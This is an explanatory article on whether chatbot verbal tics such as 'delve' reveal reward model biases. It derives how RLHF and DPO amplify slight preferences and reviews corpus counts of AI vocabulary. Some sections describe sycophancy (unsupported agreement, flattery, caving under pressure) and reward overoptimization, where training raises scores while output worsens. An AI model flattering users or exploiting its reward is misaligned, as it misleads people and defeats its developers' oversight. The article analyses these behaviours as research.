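# Chatbot Catchphrases as Evidence of Reward Model Biases

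## How chatbots learn from preferences, and what counts as a catchphrase

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. They repeat some words and phrases so often that users recognise a chatbot by them. The best-known case is "delve", whose use in scientific English jumped after chatbots became available. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, list "delve" and "intricate" among the words that these models overuse. In July 2025, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, asked a user whether to delete a piece of code. The user typed "Yes please", and the assistant replied "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, retells the exchange from the bug report that made the phrase famous. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of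 the model GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

A leading explanation for chatbot catchphrases is that they come from the later part of training, when developers reward the kinds of responses that people or other AI systems prefer. If responses containing "delve" earned slightly higher rewards, training would have pushed the model to use the word more. Its overuse would then be a visible result of a bias in the reward, which outsiders can rarely inspect. It is much less certain whether one can infer such a bias from an overused word.

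### What makes a phrase a catchphrase

A catchphrase, or verbal tic, is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model repeats across responses with little regard to whether the context needs it. This definition follows *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed both the research and users' complaints. Frequency alone does not make a phrase a tic. A technical answer has to repeat its technical terms, explicit transitions can help a reader through an argument, and reassurance may be the right reply to someone who has just disclosed something painful. OpenAI had to make the same distinction when it searched its training data for creature words. It found that "raccoon", "troll" and "pigeon" were tics like "goblin", but that most uses of "frog" fit their context.

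The same difficulty arises with sentence patterns. A sentence that denies one thing and asserts another may draw a distinction the reader needs or reject a claim nobody made, and the grammar is the same in both cases. A catchphrase is therefore different from lexical overrepresentation, which means using a word more often than people do in comparable text. Counting can establish overrepresentation, but somebody has to read the passage to show that a word was out of place.

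Catchphrases also differ from sycophancy, though users often group the two together. Sycophancy concerns what a chatbot endorses. Wu and colleagues include unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral approval, and changing an answer under pressure when the user has offered no new evidence. A chatbot can flatter a conspiracy theorist in different words each time, or open every reply with "Great question" and still correct the user's mistakes. As Jadhav points out, "Yes please" is an instruction and cannot be right or wrong, so the reply "You're absolutely right" endorsed nothing. If the user had just got a date wrong, the same reply would have been both a catchphrase and sycophancy.

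### From base model to instruct model

Developers build a chatbot in stages, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first stage produces a base model, which learns only to predict the next token of a very large body of text, most of it from the web. It has not learned to answer questions. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

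Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the question-and-answer format by training it to imitate example responses to prompts, token by token. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, people wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models, including GPT-4o. A model trained on such examples can therefore learn phrases that GPT-4o overuses before preference training begins.

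The next step uses preference data, which consist of pairs or rankings of responses to the same prompt, with a human or AI judgement of which is better. The judgement applies to the whole response, and the reason for it is seldom recorded. A catchphrase can therefore be rewarded just because it appears in responses that raters prefer for other reasons, such as a clearer explanation.

A reward model converts these choices into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The standard way to train it assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference, by which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

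$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.5. The predicted probability that a judge picks A depends only on the difference, 0.5, and is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.5 would give the same probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice, which here is 0.47 if the judge picked A and 0.97 if the judge picked B.

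The formula can also be used to measure how much a phrase adds to a response's score. The two responses in a minimal pair differ only in the feature being tested. If that feature is the word "delve", the difference between their scores is the reward bonus for "delve". If judges choose the version with "delve" 52 times in 100, a reward model that fits their choices exactly will give the word a bonus of ln(52/48), or about 0.08.

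The last step is optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the responses that scored well. Left unchecked, this can wreck the model's general abilities, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference optimization starts (most often the result of SFT). The objective is

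$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, x a prompt, y a response and π_ref the reference model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart. It is zero when they are identical, and it grows quickly when the new model often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever have written. The number β sets the price of drifting. Where the score is the same for two ways of phrasing a point, nothing in this objective pays for a departure from the reference model's habits, good or bad.

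The result is an instruct model, the assistant that people use. Current practice is more complicated than this outline. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, which often include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. So it can be hard to say which version is the model "before preference training".

### DPO and the implicit reward

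Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. Whatever the reward, the model that best trades score against penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. Developers can therefore write the probability of every recorded choice in terms of two language models, and train the chatbot on the pairs directly. Training widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, each measured by how much likelier or unlikelier it has become than it was under the reference model.

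DPO's reward is therefore implicit. No component of the system outputs it, but researchers can calculate it after training. If β is 0.1 and the trained model is twenty times as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response has an implicit reward of 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. To find the bonus for a phrase in an RLHF system, a researcher with access to the reward model scores a minimal pair and subtracts one score from the other. With DPO, the researcher needs both the trained model and its reference model, and the result also includes any other effects of training. This difference matters in practice because Meta used DPO for Llama 3, the family in which Juzek and Ward looked for the origin of the overused words.

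The two methods can also go wrong in different ways. RLHF scores responses that the model has just written, so the model can happen on a phrase that the reward model overvalues and that no rater ever saw. This can't happen in standard DPO, which trains on a fixed set of response pairs. But DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected one falling further. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to text found in neither response. A habit acquired that way would be a by-product of the optimizer and wouldn't reflect any judgement that the phrase was good.

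### AI judges and rubrics

Preference optimization is any training that makes a model produce responses that judges prefer or that score higher, and it includes both RLHF and DPO. The judges have changed since 2022, and most of the popular open datasets for DPO-style training now consist of AI judgements. Lambert says one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Human data are still used, especially in industry, where companies see them as an advantage over competitors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy with little bias, while AI judgements have little noise and more bias. Bias is the worse problem for catchphrases, because noise tends to average out over a large dataset, while a single judge's preference for a phrase does not. AI judges also tend to prefer their own output to that of other models,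 and this preference may well extend to their own stock phrases.

Other graders work from a rubric, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently. A rubric can still leave room for taste in wording. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The grader can count whether the response lists exactly five artifacts, but has to judge whether it "uses informative and engaging language", and may find certain words engaging every time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on four Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. For GLM-5, the criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness and creativity.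 Developers document these practices only in part.

Because so many things now serve as reward models, the term "reward model bias" has to be broad. It covers any bonus or penalty for a feature that does not make the response better, whether it comes from a trained reward model, DPO's implicit reward, an AI judge's choices or rubric-based grades.

### From the phrase back to the reward

Stock phrases such as "Certainly!" appear in Lambert's list of common signs of over-optimization in early chat models, the condition in which training keeps raising the score after the responses have stopped improving. But Lambert calls it an open question which error in the process produces such signs. To get from a catchphrase to a particular bias, one needs four claims, and different evidence bears on each:

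1. Chatbots overuse the phrase. Counts against comparable human text bear on this, together with a reading of whether the context called for it.
2. The overuse arose in preference optimization. The evidence is a comparison of one model immediately before and after that stage.
3. The reward was higher for responses that contained the phrase. Minimal pairs can test this directly, given access to the reward model or grader.
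4. The higher reward came from raters' taste, from an accident of the data, or from the way the reward model generalized. Experiments with human raters bear on taste and inspection of the preference data on accidents, while tests on unfamiliar prompts show how the reward model generalizes.

A phrase may instead come from the pretraining text, from imitation of model-written examples, or from side effects of the optimizer. These causes are hard to rule out with the models that developers release. Juzek and Ward compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2, which are separated by SFT, tool-use training and safety training as well as DPO. They judged preference training the most plausible cause because none of the other steps was known to make a model overuse words. That was reasonable in 2025, but the argument is weaker now that OpenAI has reported many examples with "goblin" in its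 SFT data, since imitating them could strengthen the habit.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. People in an experiment may like a word that never raised a given chatbot's reward. If a public reward model gives higher scores to responses containing a word, that is only indirect evidence about a private model.

The possible causes of a higher reward also call for different remedies. A word can earn a higher reward through an accident of the data, even if no one prefers it. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models, took their chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Any word that the larger model uses more often is therefore more common in the chosen responses, and a developer could remove the effect by balancing the pairs. The reward model may also generalize too broadly. Raters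 might choose "You're absolutely right" only when the user was right, but the reward model might still reward it after "Yes please". More training examples with messages like "Yes please" would help.

Juzek and Ward favour the hypothesis that raters prefer certain words, too slightly for anyone to notice, and that training entrenches this preference. They add that raters and the chatbot's users may expect different things of good prose. If raters did like "delve", the reward model predicted their preference correctly. The extra reward for the word is still a bias if the word makes no response better, but collecting more judgements from the same raters would only confirm the preference.

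## Theory: how a slight preference can become a constant habit

RLHF and DPO share an objective, and it has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, and suppose that training can set the probability of every possible response y freely, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. For that prompt the objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the usual device for a constraint of this kind. At the maximum, every response must satisfy

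$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds its method, DPO, on the same formula.

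To get from whole responses to a phrase, sort the possible responses into those that contain the phrase and those that don't. Let the phrase add a bonus d to the reward, and let the two groups be equally good otherwise. (Strictly, the average of exp(reward/β), leaving out the bonus, has to be the same in both.) The odds of the phrase are the probability that a response contains it divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the rescaling cancels out of them:

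$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{d}{\beta}\right)$$

If a phrase appears in 0.5% of the reference model's responses and the reward model gives it a bonus of 0.3, then with β at 0.1 the odds of the phrase appearing rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and it appears in about 9% of responses. The reward model would learn that bonus if judges picked the version with the phrase about 57 times in 100. With the same preference among judges, halving β to 0.05 squares the factor to about 403, and the phrase appears in about 67% of responses.

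If a share p of the judges pick the version with the phrase, then exp(d) is p/(1 − p), and training multiplies the odds of the phrase by p/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model was indifferent, a 51% preference stays at 51% when β = 1 but becomes 98% when β = 0.01. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider the same 51% preference with no penalty, in which case the model always gives the majority's answer. They stress that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. A catchphrase can therefore exaggerate a preference that the reward model recorded accurately.

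GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that correctly optimizing this objective reduces variety. They point out that at β = 0.001 effectively one answer is left. At that setting, a bonus of 0.01, which corresponds to a 50.25 to 49.75 split among judges, multiplies a phrase's odds by about 22,000.

### The formula on measured figures

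Juzek and Ward report both a preference for certain words and a difference in word frequency between models. Participants in their experiment preferred abstracts rich in suspect words by 52.4% to 47.6%, which amounts to a score difference of about 0.096. The verb "underscore" was about 29 times as frequent in the output of Llama 3.2 Instruct as in that of the base model. The natural logarithm of 29 is 3.37, so the formula predicts this increase from the participants' preference if β was 0.096/3.37, or about 0.03. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the same preference would make the word only 2.6 times as frequent.

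A preference too slight for raters to notice can produce a very large rise in a word's use, but only if the penalty is weak. The calculation also makes the rise easier to produce by assigning the whole preference to one word, when the abstracts in each pair differed in many. If ten words shared the preference equally, each would carry a bonus of about 0.01, and β would have to be near 0.003 to produce the same rise. The participants were also not the people whose judgements Meta used.

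The calculation treats occurrences per million words as odds, which introduces little error for a rare word. The texts in the comparison averaged roughly 230 words, so the share containing "underscore" rose from about 0.1% to about 3%, and the word's odds of appearing in a text rose by nearly the same factor as its frequency.

The formula also assumes full optimization, which is a larger assumption. If training stops early, the phrase appears less often than predicted, but training can also make it appear more often than predicted. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. When β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, training tends towards a few valid outputs and loses far more variety than the formula predicts.

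The formula also describes a single round of training, but the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* notes that modern post-training runs many rounds of feedback and optimization. If each round takes the previous round's model as its reference, the factors multiply. A 52.4% preference at β = 0.1 would then make a rare word 18 times as frequent after three rounds and 47 times after four. Repeated rounds could offset a stronger penalty if the raters' preference stayed the same throughout.

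### From a rise in frequency back to the bonus

Someone who counts words in chatbot text can observe the rise in a word's odds but has to infer the bonus that caused it. The logarithm of the rise is d/β, so the bonus d cannot be calculated without β, and the same rise could come from a strong preference or a very weak one. If the odds rose 29-fold and β was 0.1, the bonus was 0.34, which means that judges preferred the word 58% of the time. If β was 0.5, they preferred it 84% of the time. If β was 0.01, they preferred it 50.8% of the time, and an experiment would need tens of thousands of ratings to detect that preference.

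Comparisons within one training run are more reliable because β is the same for every phrase. A phrase whose odds rose 100-fold has twice the bonus of one whose odds rose tenfold. Researchers could therefore use counts to rank the biases of one reward model, but if they compared two companies' models, they could not separate a difference in bias from a difference in β.

Even the ranking holds only if nothing else changed between the two measurements. If SFT had already made "underscore" ten times as common before preference training began, preference training would have to account for only the remaining 2.9-fold rise, and at β = 0.1 a preference of 52.7% would be enough. The bonus may also be for something that accompanies the phrase, such as greater length.

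### What a comparison of two responses leaves out

A judge in preference training usually sees one prompt and two responses, but much of the annoyance of a catchphrase comes from repetition. Readers who ignore the first "delve" of the week may be irritated by the tenth.

A toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a phrase is worth 0.3 to a reader who rarely sees it, and this value falls by 0.03 for every percentage point of responses that contain it. The phrase's total benefit then peaks when it appears in 5% of responses, and above 10% each use makes a response worse. Judges who assess each pair of responses in isolation would still choose as if the phrase were worth 0.3, however common it had become. With the numbers used earlier, training at β = 0.1 would raise the phrase's frequency from 0.5% to 9% of responses, where each use has almost no value, and training at β = 0.05 would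 raise it to 67%.

A more accurate reward model would not help, because it scores each response to a prompt separately. The KL penalty grows as the phrase spreads, but it measures distance from the reference model, which is not particularly related to how much repetition readers will tolerate.

The comparisons also become less informative as the phrase spreads. When 95% of responses contain it, both responses do in about 90% of pairs, and choices between those pairs' responses give no evidence about the phrase. Human judges who read hundreds of responses may tire of the phrase and begin to mark it down, but an AI judge that reads every pair in a fresh context can't tire of it this way because it has no memory of the other pairs.

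One remedy is to make the reward depend on frequency. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The paper proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the probability that the model produces it, so that common outcomes receive less reward. Two long responses are almost never identical, so a correction applied to whole responses would miss a catchphrase that recurs in thousands of them. The developer would have to count the phrase itself as the outcome, and so would need to know about it already.

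### When the reward is wrong

The bonuses so far have reflected judges' choices. A reward model can also give a phrase a bonus that no judgement supports, and the formula amplifies it in the same way. A spurious bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the phrase by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 150 at β = 0.02.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this problem. The researchers used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimized against these imperfect copies. Too much optimization against a copy lowered the score from the original model. Overoptimization differs from the amplification of a judge's real taste because the judges would come to like the responses less, even when reading them one at a time.

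*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar declines with DPO and related methods.

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026) compared 17 training runs that started from the base model Llama-2-7B. It measured how accurately each trained model ranked responses it had not trained on, and used two public reward models to compare the trained model's own writing with the base model's. The more accurately a model ranked responses, the less often the reward models preferred its writing (the rank correlations were −0.78 and −0.79). One of the best rankers ordered 76% of unseen pairs correctly, but the stricter of the two reward models for that run preferred its writing on only 4% of prompts. A model trained with ordinary DPO ordered only 63% of pairs correctly, but the two reward models preferred its writing on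 67% and 68% of prompts.

This contrast shows that a model can predict preferences well and still produce strange output. Most of the contrast is between different training methods, so it is not evidence that more DPO makes a model worse. The judges were also reward models and could have their own biases.

### A taste for the familiar

All these calculations give a particular phrase its own bonus. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text in general. They cite findings from psychology that people like what they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They use the log-probability of a response under a base model as a measure of its familiarity, and write the reward as

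$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response, α the strength of the taste for familiarity, and ε a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives, for two equally useful responses A and B,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

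Training raises the reference probabilities of equally useful responses to the power γ and rescales them. For example, if α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5. Suppose the reference model uses two equally good story openings 60% and 40% of the time. The fifth powers of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.078 and 0.010, so after training the split is about 88 to 12, even if no rater has any view about either opening.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more familiar response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when familiarity was measured with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. A difference of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied the odds of the higher helpfulness rating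 by 1.42 to 1.47.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. A base model assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These pairs were not matched on correctness ratings, so the preferred response may have been likelier simply because it was right. One of the datasets also contains only GPT-4's judgements, not human ones. The HelpSteer result is better evidence, although clarity or length could still explain part of it.

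Zhang and colleagues estimated α = 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses that are all 200 tokens long, α therefore has to be divided by 200. At β = 0.1, this gives a power of about 1.03, which barely changes a 60 to 40 split. For responses that are all ten tokens long, the power is about 1.6. Without the adjustment for length, it would be 6.7. The measured preference could therefore narrow short answers much more than long ones, unless β is very small.

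The method that gives the paper its title asks a chatbot for several responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Models asked directly to name a US state kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas, but when asked for a distribution they came close to the frequencies in a body of pretraining text. Much of the variety therefore survives training, but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. This does not identify the cause of the repetition, because a bonus for particular phrases could leave the same variety recoverable.

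The loss of variety is not universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match, and that variety narrows most during SFT in some model families and during DPO in others.

Words that were rare in the base model are harder to explain with the typicality account. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gap between common and rare choices. If the reference model writes "highlight" twenty times for every "underscore", a power of 5 turns that ratio into 3.2 million to 1. On its face, the account predicts that "underscore" should almost disappear.

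There are two possible explanations for this. A word that is rare overall can still be the most likely choice in the sentences where it fits. If raters liked conventional closing sentences about the importance of a finding, the model would write more of them, and so use "underscore" more often. Alternatively, SFT could have made the word common before preference training amplified it.

Post-training data can create such habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In a case like this, typicality would only have to strengthen an existing habit. Typicality remains a poor explanation for a word that was still rare when preference training began.

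### Tokens that nobody preferred

*ECHO*, by Li and colleagues, gives the strongest theoretical reason to doubt an assumption shared by every account so far, that something in the preferences or the reward favoured the phrase, if only by accident. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and an output layer converts this into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Preference training changes the hidden states. Li and colleagues found that much of the change was a single shift, nearly the same at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses.

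A preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses, so a change common to both almost cancels out. In the collapsing runs that the team checked, the shared shift alone lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by about 15 to 65 per token, while the gap between them changed by at most 2.7. Because the loss barely restrains this shift, it can grow until the output layer favours one token almost everywhere.

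The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The loss compared average log-probabilities per token and used no reference model. The trained model ranked the best response first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but 96% of the samples it generated were degenerate, mostly repeating the token "textt". Most of the tokens that dominated the output in these runs never occurred in the training text, so raters cannot have preferred them.

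The team repeated the training on 17 lineages of base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen lineages collapsed within six times the original training budget. Twelve settled on a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash", which are related to the subject and look more like a verbal tic.

Li and colleagues then intervened on the shift to find out whether it caused the collapse:

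- Adding the shared shift to the hidden states of an untrained base model made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of equal size did not.
- Adding only the part of the change that varied from position to position rarely put that token on top.
- Removing the shared shift from the calculation of the rejected responses' scores during training prevented the collapse in the main Llama-2 setting.
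- Subtracting half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model as it wrote cut degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

This is good evidence that the shared shift causes the collapse. It applies less directly to chatbots, because textbook DPO did not collapse even with three times the usual training.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the margin at which each loss nearly stops changing the model. Their per-token loss keeps widening the margin until it reaches about 42 units of log-probability per token. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of the whole response, about 182 tokens on average, so it needs a margin of only about 0.3 per token. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss still left 99% of samples degenerate, so the reference model was not what protected DPO. SimPO, a popular relative of DPO that averages over tokens and has no reference model, collapsed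 only when training had three times the budget and updated all of the model's parameters. It did not collapse when training started from a model that had been through SFT, as chatbots normally have.

Catchphrases also look different from a collapse, because "delve" appears in fluent sentences, in places where a verb belongs. A catchphrase needs a much smaller push than a collapse does. The 29-fold rise of "underscore" corresponds to an increase of 3.4 in its output score relative to other words. In the SimPO run that started after SFT, the shared shift raised some tokens by about 2 at the usual budget and others by about 4 at three times the budget. Shifts of this size are far too small to make a nonsense token dominate, but they are large enough in principle to turn an occasional word into a habit. The tokens that rose by about 4 were mostly fragments of code and of other languages, so there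 is no sign yet that the mechanism favours words like "underscore".

Researchers could look for a shared shift in open models using only two saved versions of a model, one from before preference training and one from after. They would compute the shift, pass it through the output layer, and see whether it raises the model's catchphrases. Both versions have to come from after supervised fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone produces a shared shift, which raised some tokens by as much as 3.4.

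## Counting phrases in chatbot text

Inferring a reward bonus from a catchphrase requires counting the phrase first, and the counting method affects the result. The simplest measure is the number of occurrences per thousand words for a common feature such as the em dash, or per million for a rare word such as "underscore". This rate allows comparison between texts of different lengths, but it doesn't distinguish a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand responses from one that appears a hundred times in each of ten.

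The other common measure is the share of responses that contain the phrase at least once. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that every model it studied used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and that GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used "quiet" in 66%. This share rises with the length of the responses. A phrase that appears in 2% of hundred-word answers would, at the same rate per word, appear in 18% of thousand-word answers. A model can therefore seem to have started overusing a phrase when its answers have only become longer.

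### All uses and unwarranted uses

Neither measure takes account of whether the phrase belonged where it appeared. Wu and colleagues, whose review proposes measures and collected no model responses of its own, suggest reporting two figures. Take N responses from one model, in one language and one kind of task. The incidence of a pattern p is

$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}$$

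where the bracketed term is 1 if the pattern occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The contextually unwarranted incidence is

$$U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}\,A_{i,p}$$

where A is 1 if annotators judge at least one use in that response unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 200 customer complaints. The first writes "I understand how frustrating this is" in 30 replies (15%), and annotators find it out of place in 18 of them (9% of all replies). The second writes it in 40 replies (20%), but annotators find it out of place in only 6 (3% of all replies). The second chatbot uses the phrase more often but misuses it less. The rate of misuse is more direct evidence of reward model bias, because a reward model may be right to favor reassurance that fits the complaint.

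The drawback of U is that it depends on judgement. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) points out that people can perceive a text as "slop" even when no AI wrote it, and that some AI text doesn't read that way. Wu and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity from annotators, showing them examples of appropriate use and reporting how often they agree. They also recommend finding candidate phrases in one sample and testing them in another. Otherwise, some phrases will make the list only because they happened to be frequent in the first sample.

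Showing that a chatbot overuses a phrase also requires human text for comparison. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares human and model continuations, 100,000 for each language. In English, forms of "emphasize" occurred 16 times in the human text and 5,180 times in the model's. "Additionally" occurred 421 times in the model's text and never in the human text, so a plain ratio would be infinite. The published scores are consistent with a standard correction that adds half an occurrence to each count before dividing. "Additionally" then ranks first, ahead of "emphasize", which the model used twelve times as often, so the ranking depends partly on how the scoring treats words that happen to be missing from the human sample.

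### Traces in published science

In the largest count of this kind, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined 15.1 million published biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They adapted a method from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it each year, extended the 2021–2022 trend in a straight line to 2024, and compared this forecast with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential", already common, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts.

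The pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of medicine, with 190 excess words in 2021, but nearly all of those were about the subject, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were matters of style, and two thirds of these were verbs. (Juzek and Ward drew up their list of 21 focal words by combining trends of this kind with counts of model-written abstracts.)

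If chatbots account for the extra uses of "potential", they processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common ones, so they concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

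The method applies to the whole body of abstracts and cannot identify which ones were written with a chatbot's help. It also cannot distinguish one model from another, or a chatbot's "delves" from that of an author who has picked up the word from chatbots. Authors also edit chatbot text, so published papers give a filtered record of what the chatbot wrote. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing its unnatural words.

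In a follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) explain why the bound was low and correct for it. An abstract that would have contained a marker word anyway adds nothing to the excess, even if a chatbot rewrote it. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%. The excess of 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so at least 25% had passed through a model. Using larger groups of words, they estimate that models were used in 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 89% of full papers by December 2025.

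Estimates of how strongly the chatbot favors a word depend on the share of abstracts that passed through a model. If that share was 31%, the 28-fold rise of "delves" means that the word was about 88 times as common in those abstracts as in the rest. If it was 13.5%, the word was about 200 times as common. The inferred bonus in the reward depends on the logarithm of this ratio, so it differs by less than a fifth between the two cases. Not knowing β creates much more uncertainty.

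### Counts of current models

Most of those abstracts date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For current models, the widest count comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models had written on the same topics. A "tell" is a word, a short phrase or a pattern with gaps that occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones. The study found nearly 13,000 of them. Its figures for the newest model in each family, relative to the human articles, include these:

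| Model | Em dashes | A characteristic habit | Mannered prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% fewer | Corrective framing ("rather than", "not just"), 12 times | 1.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | Similar | "Less X, more Y" comparisons, 82 times | About 2.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Far fewer | Intensifiers ("absolutely", "highly"), 13 times | About 2.5 times |

"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish used in place of direct statement. The large multiples are for rare patterns, which appear less often than the multiples might lead a reader to expect. For example, Claude Opus 5 writes "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people do. If people wrote it once in a million words, Claude would write it about once in every ten 1,000-word articles.

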